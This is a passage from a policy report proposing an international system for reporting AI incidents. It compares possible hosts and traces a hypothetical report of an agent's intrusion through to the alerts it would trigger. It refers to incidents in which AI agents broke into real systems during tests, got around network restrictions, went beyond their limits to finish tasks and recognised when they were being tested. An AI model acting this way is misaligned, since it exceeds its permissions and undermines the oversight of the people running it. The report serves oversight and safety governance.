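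| OECD | A news monitor and a reporting form | High among members, lower elsewhere | Has staff and software now, but took 18 months to agree on definitions | 38 countries, including the US but not China or Singapore |
| Network of institutes | Some members test models before release | High among developers; outsiders may see a club | Possibly days | Began with ten members, including the US but not China |
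| New agency | Whatever its founding treaty allows | Unproven | Probably years | Open to negotiation |

The UN panel is poorly suited to receiving confidential reports because its job is to publish, but its wide membership is still valuable. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's strength is combining universal membership with political legitimacy, but that this inclusiveness makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The next test is the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, whose co-chairs are expected to seek common understandings on priority areas.

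Besides objecting to the panel's membership, the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, as Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025. China favours a central role for the UN, and in July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A UN host would therefore be more likely to attract China and lose the United States, while the OECD or the institutes would be more likely to attract the United States and lose China. For early warning, losing the United States would do more harm at present, because the developers involved in the known misalignment incidents of 2026 are American.

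The OECD could start soon, since it already has a form and its staff know the subject. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, told a session summarised by Digital Watch that trust in AI governance depends on inclusion and objective evidence. The OECD is weakest on inclusion, and it cannot count on steady political support either. It runs the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of G7 commitments for AI developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that incident sharing was a main subject of the G7's AI discussions in 2026, but the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

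The institutes have the best access and can reach their governments quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November about companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Institutes are also beginning to work together in pairs. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the British and Norwegian institutes plan to share testing practices and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention incident reports, but adding them would be a small step.

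However, the institutes have a conflict of interest. The British institute's own tests affected outsiders in 2026, so it would sometimes have to report on itself. Another member should check those cases.

A new agency could have the powers that the other hosts lack. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the possibility of a new institution at the UN in September, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). But creating one could take years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. Governments can move faster after a disaster. They adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but the IAEA already existed and could run it.

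Nuclear power also offers a solution to the problem of membership. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run a confidential system through which national coordinators exchange reports on unusual events at power plants. China is not an OECD member but takes part through the IAEA.

A reporting system for AI incidents could divide the work similarly. The institutes' network would receive reports, analyse them using categories based on the OECD's form, and send the analysis to the UN panel. China could exchange alerts through a separate contact point without seeing the underlying reports. This arrangement is untidy, but governments could start it within months, and it would not require the United States to accept UN authority.

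### The path of one report

Claude's intrusion in January 2026, during a test by the firm Irregular, illustrates how such a system could work. Anthropic did not find it until August. Suppose the intrusion took place on 15 January and Anthropic had instead been searching its test records every week.

The search finds the intrusion on 22 January. Anthropic immediately tells Irregular and the company whose system Claude entered, and sends the American authority a short notice by the next day. Officials there have three days to check the notice. They ask for the transcript and Irregular's network records, and confirm that the test was connected to the internet although its instructions described a simulation.

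The authority then removes the victim's name, the address of its system and the method Claude used to get in. It keeps the cause, the kind of test and the agent's permissions. Irregular's name is the hardest detail to handle. Publishing it could ruin the firm, but other developers that use Irregular need to know it was involved. The authority can solve this by asking Irregular for its client list, naming the firm in a warning to those clients, and leaving the name out of the version everyone else receives.

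The report reaches the international hub on 26 January. Analysts there look for earlier reports with the same cause. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping causes as technical (such as an open network), related to a capability (such as skill at hacking), or contextual. On 2 February the hub tells members to check the network connection before every hacking test and not to rely on the instructions given to the model. It asks each member to reply within two weeks. At the end of March it sends the assessment panel an analysis of all the quarter's reports, grouped by cause.

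| Step | Likely failure | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds and reports the intrusion | Nobody searches the records, or the company stays silent | Outsiders repeatedly report the company's incidents first |
| National authority checks the report | Officials hold it back to protect a company or a secret | Long gaps between the authority's date of receipt and the hub's |
| Authority removes sensitive detail | Officials remove the cause along with the names, or leave enough to identify the victim | Recipients ask questions that nobody at the hub can answer, or journalists name the victim |
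| Hub compares reports | Analysts miss a match because two reports use different words | A later review finds older reports with the same cause |
| Hub alerts members | Recipients ignore the alert | Few replies, or another incident with the same cause |
| Hub sends analysis to the panel | Experts treat the number of reports as a measure of danger | The assessment gives counts without figures for how much people use AI agents |

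The developer's search is the most important step because the others cannot begin until it finds something. A hub should ask developers how often they search their records and what share of their tests those searches cover.

### The same case under three models

The following comparison assumes that Anthropic finds the intrusion on 22 January in every case.

| | Assessments only | Incidents only | Both, joined |
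|---|---|---|---|
| First international warning | 1 July, in the UN panel's report | 2 February | 2 February |
| Gemini's intrusions in May | Prevented only if Anthropic warned Irregular voluntarily | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| Attack on Hugging Face in July | Probably not prevented | Probably not prevented | Slightly better chance of prevention |
| What a minister learns | A general trend, with the evidence behind it | A fault in some tests | The trend, with cases and their causes |

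Assessments alone would have been poorly timed for this case. The International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February, too soon to include it, and the UN panel's first report came out five months later. The panel could have written a special brief, but its 40 experts would have been unlikely to interrupt their work for one intrusion that did little damage.

If the body has only incident reports, the warning arrives almost three months before the Gemini test. It also reaches other organisations that test models, including the British institute, whose own test had internet access. But analysts who know only about the open network would probably treat the case as a mistake by one testing firm. Their advice would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had restricted its agents' network access and they got around the restrictions.

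The joined model could have revealed more by June. If developers had noticed and reported them, the hub would have had reports of Claude's intrusion, the first visa form and OpenAI's agents reaching the internet. In all three cases, agents went beyond their limits to complete a task. Experts on the panel could have compared these cases with experiments on persistence and told the hub that the problem probably extended beyond faulty tests. An alert might then have given OpenAI's staff a stronger reason to stop their test on 27 June, though they might still have let it continue.

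In the joined model, experts also help decide what people should report. When experiments showed that models recognise tests, for example, the panel could have asked for reports of any agent that mistook a real system for a simulation. Developers would then have looked for such cases before one caused an intrusion.

Joining the two has risks. To keep companies reporting, the hub should send the panel analyses by cause and share individual reports only with the company's consent. The panel must also remain free to criticise the hub. The extra cost is modest. A hub with 12 staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3 million a year, and the institutes could lend some of the staff.

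### Judging a pilot after a year

Governments should choose the measures before a pilot starts, or its organisers will be tempted afterwards to choose ones that make it look successful. The targets in this table are suggestions.

| Measure | Target after a year | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median detection lag | Under 25 days | Developers may report only the cases they found quickly |
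| Median time from noticing an incident to an alert | Under 14 days | A good median can hide one urgent report that took months |
| Share of verified reports from outside developers | At least 25% | The share also rises if developers report less |
| Share of recipients who confirm they acted on an alert | At least 60% | Some may reply without checking anything |
| Alerts that combine reports from two or more countries | At least three | Analysts may force a match to meet the target |
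| Share of members' serious incidents that the hub first learned about from the press | Under 20% | Journalists miss incidents too |

In the five misalignment cases from 2026 with usable dates, the median detection lag was between 51 and 74 days, so a target of 25 days would cut it by at least half. Weekly searches of test records would probably be enough to meet that target.

Small numbers will make most of these results uncertain. If 12 of 20 recipients act on an alert, the share is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. With 120 of 200, the range is 53% to 67%. A pilot with only a few members should therefore also describe individual cases, such as a company that closed an open test because of an alert. Organisers can check some of the replies by asking to see what the recipient changed.

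The total number of reports should not be a target, since it could rise in the first year simply because more people know about the system. The number of reports describing incidents the public did not already know about is more informative. If there are none after a year, developers are sending the hub only what they would have published anyway, and governments should change the incentives before adding more members.
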